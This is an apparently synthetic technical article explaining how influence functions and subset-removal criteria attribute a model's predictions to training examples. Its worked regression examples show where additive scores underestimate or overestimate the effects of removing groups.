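# Influence functions and subset-removal criteria for training data attribution: how they score single examples, groups and diverse subsets

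## What it means to trace a prediction to training examples

Training data attribution is the problem of tracing a machine-learning model's output on some input back to the training examples it depends on. Suppose an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into named classes, labels a new photograph "deer". During training, an optimiser adjusted the classifier's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs mostly matched the labels on a large set of example photographs, so the label "deer" must depend on those photographs rather than on a hand-written rule. CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes that much of this research uses, has 50,000 training images, of which 5,000 show deer. Some of those deer images presumably matter more than others for this particular photograph, and some horse images may matter too, because the classifier also had to learn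 to tell deer from horses.

The query is the input whose prediction needs explaining. An attribution method takes a query and returns a score for each training example, a subset of the examples, or both. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) shows query images from CIFAR-10 next to the training images that different methods rank highest. The uses it gives for attribution include explaining recommendations, detecting plagiarism or memorisation, and paying the people whose creative work a model learned from.

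The results of training data attribution, in the sense used here, are claims about what the model would do if its training data were different. A search for deer pictures that look like the query might instead find good evidence that the label is right, but the model might have given the same label without any of those pictures. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these as, respectively, contributive attribution (how training data shapes behaviour) and corroborative attribution (which sources support an output).

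### Remove, retrain, compare

The standard definition turns "depends on" into an experiment. Train the model on the full dataset. Take away a subset S, train again from scratch by the same procedure, and compare the two models on the query. Tailor and colleagues write the result as

$$\mathcal{I}(S; x_*) = \ell_*(\hat\theta^{\setminus S}) - \ell_*(\hat\theta)$$

Here $x_*$ is the query, $\hat\theta$ denotes the parameters after training on all the data, and $\hat\theta^{\setminus S}$ denotes the parameters after training without $S$. The function $\ell_*$ is the loss on the query, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The difference is the leave-subset-out effect of $S$. Classifiers usually use the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's probability as their loss. So if the correct label is "deer" and the model gives it a probability of 0.92 with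 all the data and 0.50 without $S$, the loss rises from 0.08 to 0.69, and the effect of $S$ on this query is 0.61. The effect can also be negative, for instance if $S$ consists of mislabeled deer and the model does better without them.

This comparison is usually called "counterfactual". *GUDA* (2026), a paper on attribution for image generators, uses the word in a purely operational sense. The attribution is the difference between a model trained with a group of examples and a model trained without it. In this sense, the word implies no finer claim about causes.

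Chance in training complicates this comparison. The parameters start from random values and the optimiser processes the examples in a random order, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models. A single retraining without S therefore mixes the effect of S with chance differences between runs. To address this, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, define the target as an average over training runs. In their removal experiments, Tailor and colleagues start every run from the same parameters and keep the data in the same order. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, compare the distributions of models that training can produce with and without an example. An example can then matter by changing the average prediction or how much the models vary. In a small regression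 problem of theirs, removing one data point shifts the average prediction the most, while removing another shifts it only modestly but makes the retrained models disagree much more.

The bigger obstacle is the amount of computation. Each retraining gives the effect of only one subset, so measuring every CIFAR-10 training image separately takes 50,000 training runs. That number grows in proportion to the dataset, but the number of possible subsets of M images grows much faster as M increases, which makes it far harder to find the one with the largest effect. A collection of only 100 items has about 17 trillion subsets of size 10. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that searching them all at one microsecond per subset would take roughly 200 days, and that subsets of 11 would take about 4.5 years. A training run takes far longer than a microsecond, and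 CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of deer alone. Choosing the ten images with the largest individual effects is not a reliable substitute for the search, because a group's effect can be much larger or smaller than the sum of its members' effects. Every practical method therefore replaces retraining on each subset with a faster calculation.

### Three choices

Two attribution methods often rank the same training images quite differently for the same query. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that specification mismatch is a deeper cause of this than error in approximating the retraining experiment. The methods estimate different quantities, so their rankings could differ even if each method calculated its own quantity exactly. This makes it harder to claim that one method beats another, because a method may score low on a test only because the test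 measures a different quantity from the one it estimates. Three choices account for most of the difference between influence functions and the criteria that score whole subsets.

One choice is what to measure on the query. The loss is the common default, but it requires the query's correct label, which a person with a new photograph may not have. Without a label, one can compare outputs directly, for example the raw score for "deer" before the classifier converts its scores into probabilities. Bae and colleagues leave the quantity open and mention loss, log probability and margin (roughly, how far the correct class is ahead of its rivals). Tailor and colleagues measure how certain the model is about its output, whatever that output is.

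Certainty needs a unit, and theirs comes from information theory. Entropy measures how much uncertainty a probability distribution contains; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. In their certainty model the output on the query is an uncertain number with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. The entropy of a Gaussian depends on its variance v and on nothing else:

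$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\, v)$$

The entropy does not depend on the mean, so a model can be just as certain of a wrong answer as of a right one. Attribution uses the change in entropy, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(v_2/v_1)$ when the variance goes from $v_1$ to $v_2$. If withholding some deer pictures doubles the variance, the entropy rises by half the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.35 nats, whether the variance went from 1 to 2 or from 0.01 to 0.02. But an ordinary trained network gives one output for each photograph and no variance, so anyone who wants to score certainty has to supply the variance first.

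A method also needs a way to score groups. The simplest is to score each example separately and add up the scores. This is how people normally use influence functions, which estimate how a loss or prediction would change if one training example had slightly less weight. One pass scores every image, and the best group of any size is then the top-scoring images, so no combinatorial search is needed. However, adding up separate scores ignores interactions between examples. The alternative is to score the set as a whole, so that an image's contribution depends on which other images are in the set. This brings back the search problem, and methods that score whole sets usually approximate the search by building the set one example at a time. Min, Chen and Li (2026) make the practical case for scoring whole sets in *GRASP*. People who curate training data for language models keep or drop coherent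 slices of a corpus, seldom single sentences, so the prediction they can use is one about the whole slice.

A subset's contribution can be measured by removing it from the training data or by training on it alone. Removing it shows how much worse the model does without the subset, given everything else it still has. Training on it alone shows how far a model gets with nothing else. For certainty, the corresponding scores are information loss, the rise in entropy about the query when the subset is missing, and information gain, the fall in entropy when the model learns only from the subset. Matlin and colleagues give a reason to be careful about treating these as interchangeable, though in a slightly different setting: removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole mixture of data are distinct experiments, and an estimate for one does not justify conclusions about another.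 People already draw this kind of conclusion from influence functions, which calculate the effect of a tiny change in weight, when they read the result as the effect of removal.

### Two copies of one photograph

Repeated training examples show why these choices matter. Suppose the training set holds two copies of a photograph that closely resembles the query, and no other example helps much with the prediction. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

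| Copies in the training set | Probability of "deer" | Loss on the query |
|---|---|---|
| two | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| one | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| none | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Removing one of the two copies raises the loss by only 0.01, because the model still learns from the other. Removing the other copy instead has the same effect, so the two separate effects add up to 0.02. Removing both copies raises the loss by 0.61, about thirty times that sum.

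If the training set contains neither copy, adding one lowers the loss by 0.60, and then adding the other lowers it by a further 0.01. Scoring each copy by its effect when added first gives a total of 1.20, about twice the pair's combined effect of 0.61. Adding up separate scores therefore greatly understates the pair's effect when each copy is scored by removal, and overstates it when each is scored by being added first.

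Redundancy is the general name for this overlap between examples that teach the model the same thing, with exact copies as the extreme case. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, conclude that the value of a training point is a function of what else is in the set, and that no single number can stand in for it. If R(S) is the error of a model that has learned from the set S, the value of point i in that company is

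$$g_i(S) = R(S) - R(S \cup \{i\})$$

Leave-one-out scoring removes one example at a time from the full data, so it evaluates this function with every other point present, and a redundant point looks worthless. In Bai and Zhi's idealised model, the points fall into groups, and the model can learn everything a group teaches from any one of its members. If every group has at least two members, every leave-one-out score in the dataset is zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates the same effect with clusters of points and a line separating two classes. Removing any one point from a cluster of several doesn't move the line, so only the point that is alone in its cluster gets a nonzero score. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains the effect in terms of unique and shared information. Removing an example takes away only the information unique to it, because the other examples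 still contain the information they share with it.

Real datasets contain such repeats, although they are usually not exact copies. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found no exact duplicates in CIFAR-10, but 3.25% of the test images had a near-duplicate, usually in the training set. In CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, the figure was 10%.

### Which subset to look for

Whether redundancy is a problem depends on what the subset is for. Someone who wants to know why the classifier labelled the photograph "deer" will look at perhaps ten training images, and ten near-identical ones are hardly more useful than one. In interviews reported in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), people trying to understand a model's error preferred a group of training examples to a single one. They wanted the group to be large enough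 to show some variety and small enough not to overwhelm them. *AIDE* (2024) describes a method for choosing explanatory examples that also favours variety. It measures the diversity of a set as one minus the average similarity between pairs of its members. This method would normally select only one of two copies of the same photograph.

That list would be wrong for an auditor, who needs every copy of a photograph if its owner has withdrawn permission to use it or an attacker has planted it with a false label. Deleting one of the two copies would lower the probability of "deer" only from 0.92 to 0.91. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) makes the same point about machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training examples from a finished model: some of that influence remains when similar examples stay in the data.

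A coreset is a small part of the training set that still produces a good model when used alone. Bai and Zhi note that a near-duplicate of a point already in the set adds almost nothing, however high its individual score. The examples that best explain a prediction about one deer photograph would also make a poor coreset, because the model has to recognise frogs and trucks too. Collecting the examples that mattered most to the existing model is not enough either. Matlin and colleagues point out that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it, while other data becomes useful only after the model has learned enough to use it.

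## How influence functions score an example, and why group scores are sums

An influence function estimates how removing a training example would change the model's loss on a query, without retraining the model. It takes the derivative of the query's loss with respect to the example's weight and assumes that the loss keeps changing at that rate until the weight reaches zero. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

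### From a change of weight to a score

Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on training example $i$, and suppose that training finds the parameters with the lowest total loss over all N examples. Now take a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its weight away from example $i$:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \Big[\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)\Big]$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the ordinary trained model, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the example is gone. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every $\varepsilon$

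$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) - \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiate this with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon$ to zero. The sum contributes $H\,d\hat\theta/d\varepsilon$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The other term contributes $-\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$. Solving for the derivative gives

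$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

The chain rule turns this movement of the parameters into a change in the query's loss, and that change is the score:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IF}}(i; x_*) = \nabla\ell_*(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

A positive score means that removing the example should raise the query's loss, so the example was helping. (Some papers flip the sign or divide by N, which doesn't affect which examples matter most.) The training gradient describes how the example influences the parameters during training. The inverse Hessian uses this gradient to estimate how the parameters would shift if the example were removed. The shift is large in directions that the other examples hardly constrain. The query gradient is then used to estimate how much the shift would change the query's loss.

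The formula can score many examples efficiently because its first two factors don't involve the training example. Grosse and colleagues explain that one computes $\nabla\ell_*^\top H^{-1}$ once per query and then takes its dot product with each training gradient.

For a group, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, reduce the weight of every member of S together. The derivation goes through as before, with a sum of gradients in place of one:

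$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IF}}(S; x_*) = \nabla\ell_*(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta) = \sum_{i\in S}\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IF}}(i; x_*)$$

So the additive group score is not an extra assumption that someone could drop while keeping the rest. To see where the interactions went, give each example its own weight reduction $\varepsilon_i$ and expand the query's loss as a Taylor series:

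$$\ell_*(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_N) = \ell_* + \sum_i \varepsilon_i\,\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IF}}(i;x_*) + \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j B_{ij} + \dots$$

The terms $B_{ij}$ with $i \neq j$ are the lowest-order terms in which one example's effect depends on another's absence. An influence function leaves them out because it keeps only first-order terms. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) also observe in *TRAK* that a first-order expansion in the example weights is equivalent to assuming additivity. Two copies of one deer photograph have identical gradients and therefore identical scores, so the pair's score is exactly double that of one copy, regardless of the actual effect of removing both.

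### Linear regression and the missing leverage factor

In linear regression the exact effect of removing one example has a simple formula, so one can check the approximation. The model predicts $x^\top\theta$ for an input vector $x$, and training minimises the squared error. Let $C = \sum_j x_j x_j^\top$, let $\hat y_i$ be the fitted prediction on example $i$, and let $r_i = \hat y_i - y_i$ be its residual. Applied to the prediction at the query rather than to the loss, the influence function estimates that removing example $i$ changes the prediction by

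$$\underbrace{x_*^\top C^{-1} x_i}_{\text{input part}}\;\times\;\underbrace{r_i}_{\text{label part}}$$

The input part measures how closely the model ties its output at $x_i$ to its output at the query. In a Bayesian regression with a flat prior, it equals the covariance between the two outputs, up to a factor of the noise variance. The example's label affects the score only through the residual. An example that the model fits perfectly has a residual of zero, so it scores zero however close it is to the query. By contrast, the variance of a Gaussian regression doesn't depend on the labels, so the certainty score of Tailor and colleagues, information loss, doesn't include the residual.

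The exact change, a standard result that Hu and colleagues quote from the statistics literature, is

$$x_*^\top(\hat\theta^{\setminus i} - \hat\theta) = \frac{x_*^\top C^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-h_{ii}}, \qquad h_{ii} = x_i^\top C^{-1}x_i$$

Here $h_{ii}$ is the leverage of example $i$, the amount by which the fitted prediction at its input rises when its label rises by one unit. The influence function leaves out the factor $1/(1-h_{ii})$ because it uses the curvature $C$ of the full dataset, although removing the example also removes its contribution to $C$.

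A small made-up dataset shows the size of the problem. We fit a line through the origin to four points: one at x = 1 with label 5, two at x = 1 with label 14, and one at x = 3 with label 29. The best slope is 10. The query is x = 1, so the prediction equals the slope.

| Point removed | Residual | Leverage | Influence estimate | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | 5 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
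| (1, 14), either one | −4 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.36 |
| (3, 29) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The influence function ranks (1, 5) first, but removing (3, 29) changes the prediction more than twice as much. The point at x = 3 has a small residual only because it has pulled the line three quarters of the way to its own label. Without it, the slope is 11, the prediction at x = 3 is 33, and the error there is 4 rather than 1. In general, a high-leverage point shrinks its own residual, so the influence function underestimates the effect of removing it.

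Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen in far less special datasets. In their Theorem 3.1, the labels follow a straight-line relationship except for errors on two points, and the query is a weighted average of those two inputs. Whenever one of the two has higher leverage than the other, some ratio of the errors makes the influence function miss the most influential single point. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens. In a regression with d coefficients the leverages add up to d, so with ten coefficients and a thousand points the average is 0.01 and the correction barely matters for most points. It does matter for the extreme points, which are the ones a search for the most influential example is meant to find. The same averaging argument doesn't show that leverages are small in a network with millions of parameters and 50,000 training images, because the parameters outnumber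 the images.

### Versions for large networks

A ResNet-9, a small image classifier common in this research, has roughly two million parameters. Its Hessian therefore has about four trillion entries, and nobody inverts a matrix that large directly. The methods that later serve as baselines differ mainly in what they use instead.

Most of them start from the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, which is the Hessian computed as if the network's outputs were linear in its parameters. Unlike the true Hessian, $G$ never has negative eigenvalues. Adding a small positive number $\lambda$ to its diagonal, called damping, makes it invertible.

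The crudest option is the gradient dot product, $\nabla\ell_*^\top\nabla\ell_i$. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that this is the influence function with the identity matrix in place of the curvature. It therefore treats all directions in parameter space the same, however tightly the other examples constrain the model along them.

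TRAK keeps the curvature but shrinks the space. Park and colleagues take the output $f = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, and approximate it as linear in the parameters near their trained values. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose input vectors are the gradients of $f$. These gradients have millions of entries, so the method multiplies them by a random matrix that approximately preserves their dot products and leaves much shorter vectors $\phi$. With $\Phi$ as the matrix whose rows are the short vectors of the training examples, the score is

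$$\phi_*^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

This has the same form as the regression formula, an input part times a label part, with $1-p_i$ in place of the residual. The full method averages these quantities over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and then sets small scores to zero. It uses subsets partly to handle duplicated examples, because a copy's usefulness is easier to see in a model trained without the other copy.

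Park and colleagues dropped the leverage-type denominator from the exact formula that TRAK adapts, after finding that it had little effect on the estimates. This finding is compatible with Theorem 3.1, despite the apparent conflict, because of how *TRAK* measures accuracy. Its benchmark is a rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs over random halves of the training set, and misjudging a few extreme points would barely lower that correlation. Hu and colleagues warn that estimates can correlate well with true effects and still mislead about extreme points.

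EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues scaled to 52 billion parameters, keeps all the parameters and simplifies the curvature. It treats the layers as independent. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of the incoming activations and the gradient at the layer's output, and EK-FAC assumes that these two are statistically independent. The layer's block of $G$ then factors into two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that means two matrices of about a million entries each instead of one with a trillion. EK-FAC then keeps the eigenvectors of this factored matrix and re-estimates its eigenvalues from data, which is why its name includes "eigenvalue-corrected".

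More data doesn't remove the error from these independence assumptions. Iterative solvers avoid the assumptions but can need thousands of steps per query. Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and refines it iteratively, usually converging in under 200 steps. On a convolutional network, its scores averaged over several models reached a rank correlation of 0.6 with retraining, against 0.25 for EK-FAC. Much of the gain seems to come from low-curvature directions, because the scores predicted retraining noticeably worse when Wang and colleagues projected these directions away. Some earlier comparisons had found influence functions no better than plain gradient dot products. This result suggests that their poor performance came at least partly from solves that hadn't converged rather than from the formula.

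### RelatIF: dividing by an example's overall pull

A large residual raises an example's score for every query. The most influential examples for a deer photograph and a truck photograph may therefore be the same few mislabeled or odd images. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured this on CIFAR-10 by taking the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. These could have been 50,000 different images, but influence functions returned only 4,869. The model gave the labels of these 4,869 images an average probability of 0.51.

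Their remedy is to ask for the largest effect on the query per unit of disturbance to the model as a whole. One version limits how far the parameters may move, and divides the score by $\|H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i\|$. The other limits the expected squared change in the model's losses, which leads to

$$\frac{\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IF}}(i;x_*)}{\sqrt{\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IF}}(i;x_i)}}$$

The denominator contains the example's influence on its own loss. Geometrically, the ordinary score is a projection, so it grows both with the length of the change an example causes and with that change's alignment with the query. Dividing by the length leaves a cosine, which measures only alignment.

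Linear regression shows why mislabeled examples lose their advantage. The example's own influence is $r_i^2 h_{ii}$, so the residual cancels and the size of the normalised score for the query's prediction is

$$\frac{|x_*^\top C^{-1}x_i|}{\sqrt{h_{ii}}}$$

A wrong label can still flip the sign of the score but can no longer inflate it. Tailor and colleagues show that the same independence from labels holds more generally for single-output models. RelatIF is closely related to their information loss for single examples. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the normalised score returned 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.93.

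The cosine also divides by the square root of the leverage, which lowers the scores of unusual inputs, whereas the exact removal effect multiplies by $1/(1-h_{ii})$, which raises them. RelatIF therefore deliberately departs from the effect of removing an example and retraining. Barshan and colleagues removed the top example for each of 100 queries from the training set of a logistic regression on handwritten digits and retrained. The examples chosen by RelatIF changed the parameters and the training losses about ten times less than those chosen by influence functions. This makes RelatIF reasonable for finding typical examples that explain a prediction, but poorly suited to finding label errors. RelatIF also still scores each example separately, so two copies of a photograph get equal scores and appear together in the ranking.

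### What the scores estimate without a unique optimum

The derivation assumes that training reaches a single best set of parameters. Deep networks violate this assumption because many parameter settings fit the data equally well and people usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The formula still produces scores, and researchers have proposed several explanations of what they mean.

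Grosse and colleagues use a local response function, the proximal Bregman response function. It replaces the training loss with an objective that penalises changes in the network's outputs on the training data and in its parameters. The trained network is the optimum of this objective by construction, so the derivation applies and gives the score with $G + \lambda I$ in place of $H$. Under this definition, the score describes how an existing network responds to a small change, which is a weaker claim than one about retraining from scratch. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this local response but left open how well it matches the effects of training. They expected it to miss, for instance, large rearrangements of what a network has learned.

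Another account follows the training run itself. Suppose that gradient descent takes steps of size $\eta$ and that the curvature and the example's gradient $g_i$ stay constant. The sensitivity $r_t$ of the parameters to the example's weight (a vector here, not a residual) then changes at each step as

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H)\,r_t + \eta\, g_i$$

Each step partly erases the example's earlier effect and adds a new one. The two balance when $r = H^{-1}g_i$, which is the influence function. After only $K$ steps of size $\eta$, the sensitivity in a direction with curvature $s$ is roughly $1/(s+\lambda)$ times the gradient, with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. For example, 100 steps of size 0.1 give $\lambda = 0.1$. Damping therefore represents limited training time, though it had looked like a numerical fix. Bae and colleagues derived this in 2024 for their method SOURCE, which divides training into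 segments and approximates each in this way. Ordinary damped influence functions are approximately equivalent to SOURCE with one segment.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed the assumption of constant curvature. They proved, without requiring convexity, that if training settles into a local minimum, with suitably shrinking steps and some further conditions, the sensitivity converges to the influence function plus a component along directions in which the loss is completely flat. Since different runs end in different minima, the result describes a distribution. Shifting the parameters of a network from one run by the influence estimate gives approximately a draw from the networks that training without the example would produce. In a small regression task on concrete strength, the predictions of the two methods reached a correlation of about 90% late in training, and the flat component had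 little effect.

This reading also weakens the old criticism that influence functions fail to predict the result of leaving out one example. Removing one image from a large dataset shifts the distribution of trained networks very slightly, and chance differences between two runs can easily be larger than this shift. A single retraining is therefore weak evidence for or against the estimate, and a reliable test has to average over enough runs.

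Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, drop the Hessian altogether. They consider a probability distribution over parameters near the trained ones, which favours parameters with low training loss. Differentiating the query's average loss under this distribution with respect to an example's weight gives a covariance, so the estimated effect of removal is

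$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(\theta),\, \ell_*(\theta)\big)$$

A deer photograph supports the query if small disturbances to the model's parameters that raise the loss on the photograph also tend to raise the loss on the query. The method estimates the covariance between the two losses by changing the parameters with noisy gradient steps and recording both losses along the way. For models with a well-behaved optimum, the leading term of this covariance is the classical influence function. On CIFAR-10, the method predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC but took around five times as long, though it was far faster than EK-FAC on the largest language models that Kreer and colleagues timed. Its weakness is that the definition of the score includes two sampling settings, the strength of the pull towards the trained parameters and the level of noise, and there is no settled way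 to choose them.

The higher-order interactions that Kreer and colleagues say their score captures are among parameters, not among training examples. Covariance is linear in each argument, so the covariance of the query's loss with the summed loss of a group is the sum of the members' covariances. The score is still a first derivative with respect to the example weights, and two copies of a photograph count exactly twice as much as one.

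## What removing a whole group does

An additive score leaves out interactions between training examples. Linear regression shows what the sum omits, because it has an exact formula for the effect of removing a group.

Let $X_S$ be the matrix whose rows are the removed inputs, and let $r_S$ be the list of their residuals under the original fit. At the original optimum, the terms $x_i r_i$ add up to zero over the whole training set, so the terms from $S$ exactly balance those from the other examples. Removing $S$ upsets this balance, and the parameters have to move until the remaining points balance among themselves:

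$$\big(C - X_S^\top X_S\big)\big(\hat\theta^{\setminus S} - \hat\theta\big) = X_S^\top r_S$$

The matrix on the left is the curvature that remains without $S$. Solving this equation gives the exact change in the prediction at the query, which Hu and colleagues state as their Proposition 3.2:

$$x_*^\top\big(\hat\theta^{\setminus S} - \hat\theta\big) = x_*^\top C^{-1}X_S^\top\,(I - M_S)^{-1}\,r_S, \qquad M_S = X_S C^{-1} X_S^\top$$

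The diagonal of $M_S$ contains the leverages of the removed points. An off-diagonal entry $h_{ij}$, called the cross-leverage, is how much the fitted prediction at input $i$ rises when the label of example $j$ rises by one unit.

The product $(I-M_S)^{-1}r_S$ is the list of errors that the refitted model makes on the removed points. An influence function uses $r_S$ instead, which are the errors of a model that trained on those points. The difference shows up clearly in the series

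$$(I-M_S)^{-1} = I + M_S + M_S^2 + \dots$$

Hu and colleagues prove that these terms correspond one-to-one with the terms of the Taylor series in the examples' weight. An influence function keeps $I$ and drops the rest. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) is one attempt to restore pairwise interactions. Correcting each example for its own leverage makes the individual effects exact, but it uses only the diagonal of $M_S$, so the group score is still a sum of individual effects.

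For two examples the formula is short enough to read directly. Write $A_i$ for the exact change from removing $i$ alone, and $A_{ij}$ for the change from removing both. With $a_i = x_*^\top C^{-1}x_i$ as the input part of example $i$'s score and $D = (1-h_{ii})(1-h_{jj})$, the pair's effect is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{A_i + A_j + \dfrac{h_{ij}}{D}\,\big(a_i r_j + a_j r_i\big)}{1 - h_{ij}^2/D}$$

If the cross-leverage is zero, the pair's effect is exactly the sum of the two individual effects. Otherwise, the $h_{ij}^2$ in the denominator inflates the effect, while the extra term in the numerator can increase or decrease it. Hu and colleagues call the two resulting failures amplification and cancellation.

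### Amplification

Suppose the training set holds $c$ identical copies of a point, labels included, and each copy has leverage $h$. Removing all of them has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. This ratio always exceeds $c$ when there are at least two copies. (The product $ch$ has to stay below 1, or the remaining data would no longer determine the fit.) With $h = 0.1$, removing two copies has 2.25 times the effect of removing one, removing five has 9 times the effect, and removing nine has 81 times. With $h = 0.001$, removing ten copies has 10.09 times the effect of removing one, so there the sum is nearly right. The size of the error depends on $ch$, the total leverage of the copies, which measures how far the prediction at that input rests on the copies themselves. In a regression, two copies would need a leverage of about 0.49 each to produce the gap in the deer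 example, where removing both copies had 61 times the effect of removing one.

Summing the influence scores of single examples therefore underestimates the effect of removing a group of copies. The same holds for a group of similar examples if their labels pull the fit in the same direction. If their labels fall on both sides of the fitted line, the pulls partly cancel and removing the group may have little effect.

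Ranking examples by their individual effects can also select the wrong group. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, two similar points with large residuals have the largest individual effects, but the most influential pair consists of two other points with high leverage. Their Theorem 3.5 generalises this to two clusters of $c$ copies. Whenever one cluster has higher leverage than the other, even a ranking by exact individual effects chooses the wrong cluster for some ratio of label errors, so better estimates for single examples can't fix the problem.

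Some evidence also comes from neural networks. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch on different combinations of 24 groups of examples, several of which taught the same arithmetic step. They then fitted datamodels, which predict performance from which groups were in the training data. When they removed every group that taught one required step, the additive datamodel had a root-mean-square error of 2.74, against 1.40 for the best model with interactions. But two other models with interactions had larger errors than the additive one, at 3.87 and 6.29, so adding interactions only helps if the model can estimate them from the available retraining runs.

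### Cancellation and masking

Cancellation means that removing a group has less effect than removing only part of it. In a made-up example, we fit a straight line with an intercept to the points (−2, −1), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, −2), and take the prediction at x = 0.5 as the query.

| Points removed | Prediction at x = 0.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.70 | |
| (−2, −1) | −0.50 | +0.20 |
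| (2, −2) | 0.05 | +0.75 |
| (−2, −1) and (2, −2) | 0.00 | +0.70 |
| (1, 0) | −0.99 | −0.29 |
| (1, 0) and (2, −2) | 0.42 | +1.12 |

The two low points at the ends have the largest individual effects, and the only positive ones. An additive method would select them as the pair that raises the prediction most and would estimate the change at 0.95. The actual change is 0.70, less than the effect of removing (2, −2) alone. Without (2, −2), the low point on the left tilts the line upwards to the right, which lifts the prediction slightly above zero. Removing the left point as well removes this tilt.

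Removing (2, −2) and (1, 0) together raises the prediction more than removing any other pair, although removing (1, 0) alone lowers it more than removing any other single point. This happens because (1, 0) helps hold the line up while (2, −2) is present, but holds it down once (2, −2) is gone. Masking is when a point belongs to the most influential group but you can't tell this from its individual effect.

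Hu and colleagues prove that cancellation can make a ranking fail whenever two points have nonzero cross-leverage. For some ratio of the errors in their labels, the ranking chooses the pair even though removing both points has less effect than removing one of them alone. Like their other theorems, this one doesn't show how common such failures are.

### Remove, refit, rescore

To deal with masking, adaptive greedy removal drops the highest-scoring example, refits the model, rescores the remaining examples, and repeats until the group is large enough. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, trace the idea to a 1980 book on regression diagnostics. In the five-point example, the procedure first removes (2, −2). Under the new line, removing (1, 0) would raise the prediction by a further 0.37, while removing (−2, −1) would lower it by 0.05, so the procedure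 removes (1, 0) next and finds the best pair.

Hu and colleagues prove that adaptive removal works for cancelling pairs in their regression setting, provided that the most influential single example belongs to the most influential pair. They don't prove it for larger groups. In a synthetic dataset of 1,000 points, they placed two clusters of 50 on opposite sides of the true relationship. Adaptive removal and one-pass ranking did about equally well for groups smaller than 50, but adaptive removal was clearly better for larger groups.

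They also compared the two procedures on real data, with 50 test queries in each setting. They used linear regression on 1,030 concrete samples, logistic regression on 3,254 waveforms, and a two-layer network trained on 5,000 images of handwritten digits. In all three settings, and at every group size they tried, the adaptive procedure had a larger average effect and won on more queries. They repeated the network comparison with five random seeds and got the same result, although the share of queries won varied. This is good evidence that rescoring helps, but nobody knows what the most influential groups in these datasets are, so the experiments don't show how close either heuristic came to finding them.

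Removing examples in steps requires retraining after each step, whereas a one-pass ranking only needs the original networks. Hu and colleagues averaged over five networks to reduce chance differences between runs, so removing 50 images one at a time for 50 queries would have taken about 10,000 retraining runs. They instead removed five images per step and started each network from its previous parameters, which cut training from 30 epochs (passes through the data) to 8. The experiment still took about 28 hours, at roughly 200 seconds per step for each query. Even in linear regression, where refitting is fast, Huang and colleagues calculate that the computation needed to remove a fixed fraction of the data this way grows with the square of the dataset's size.

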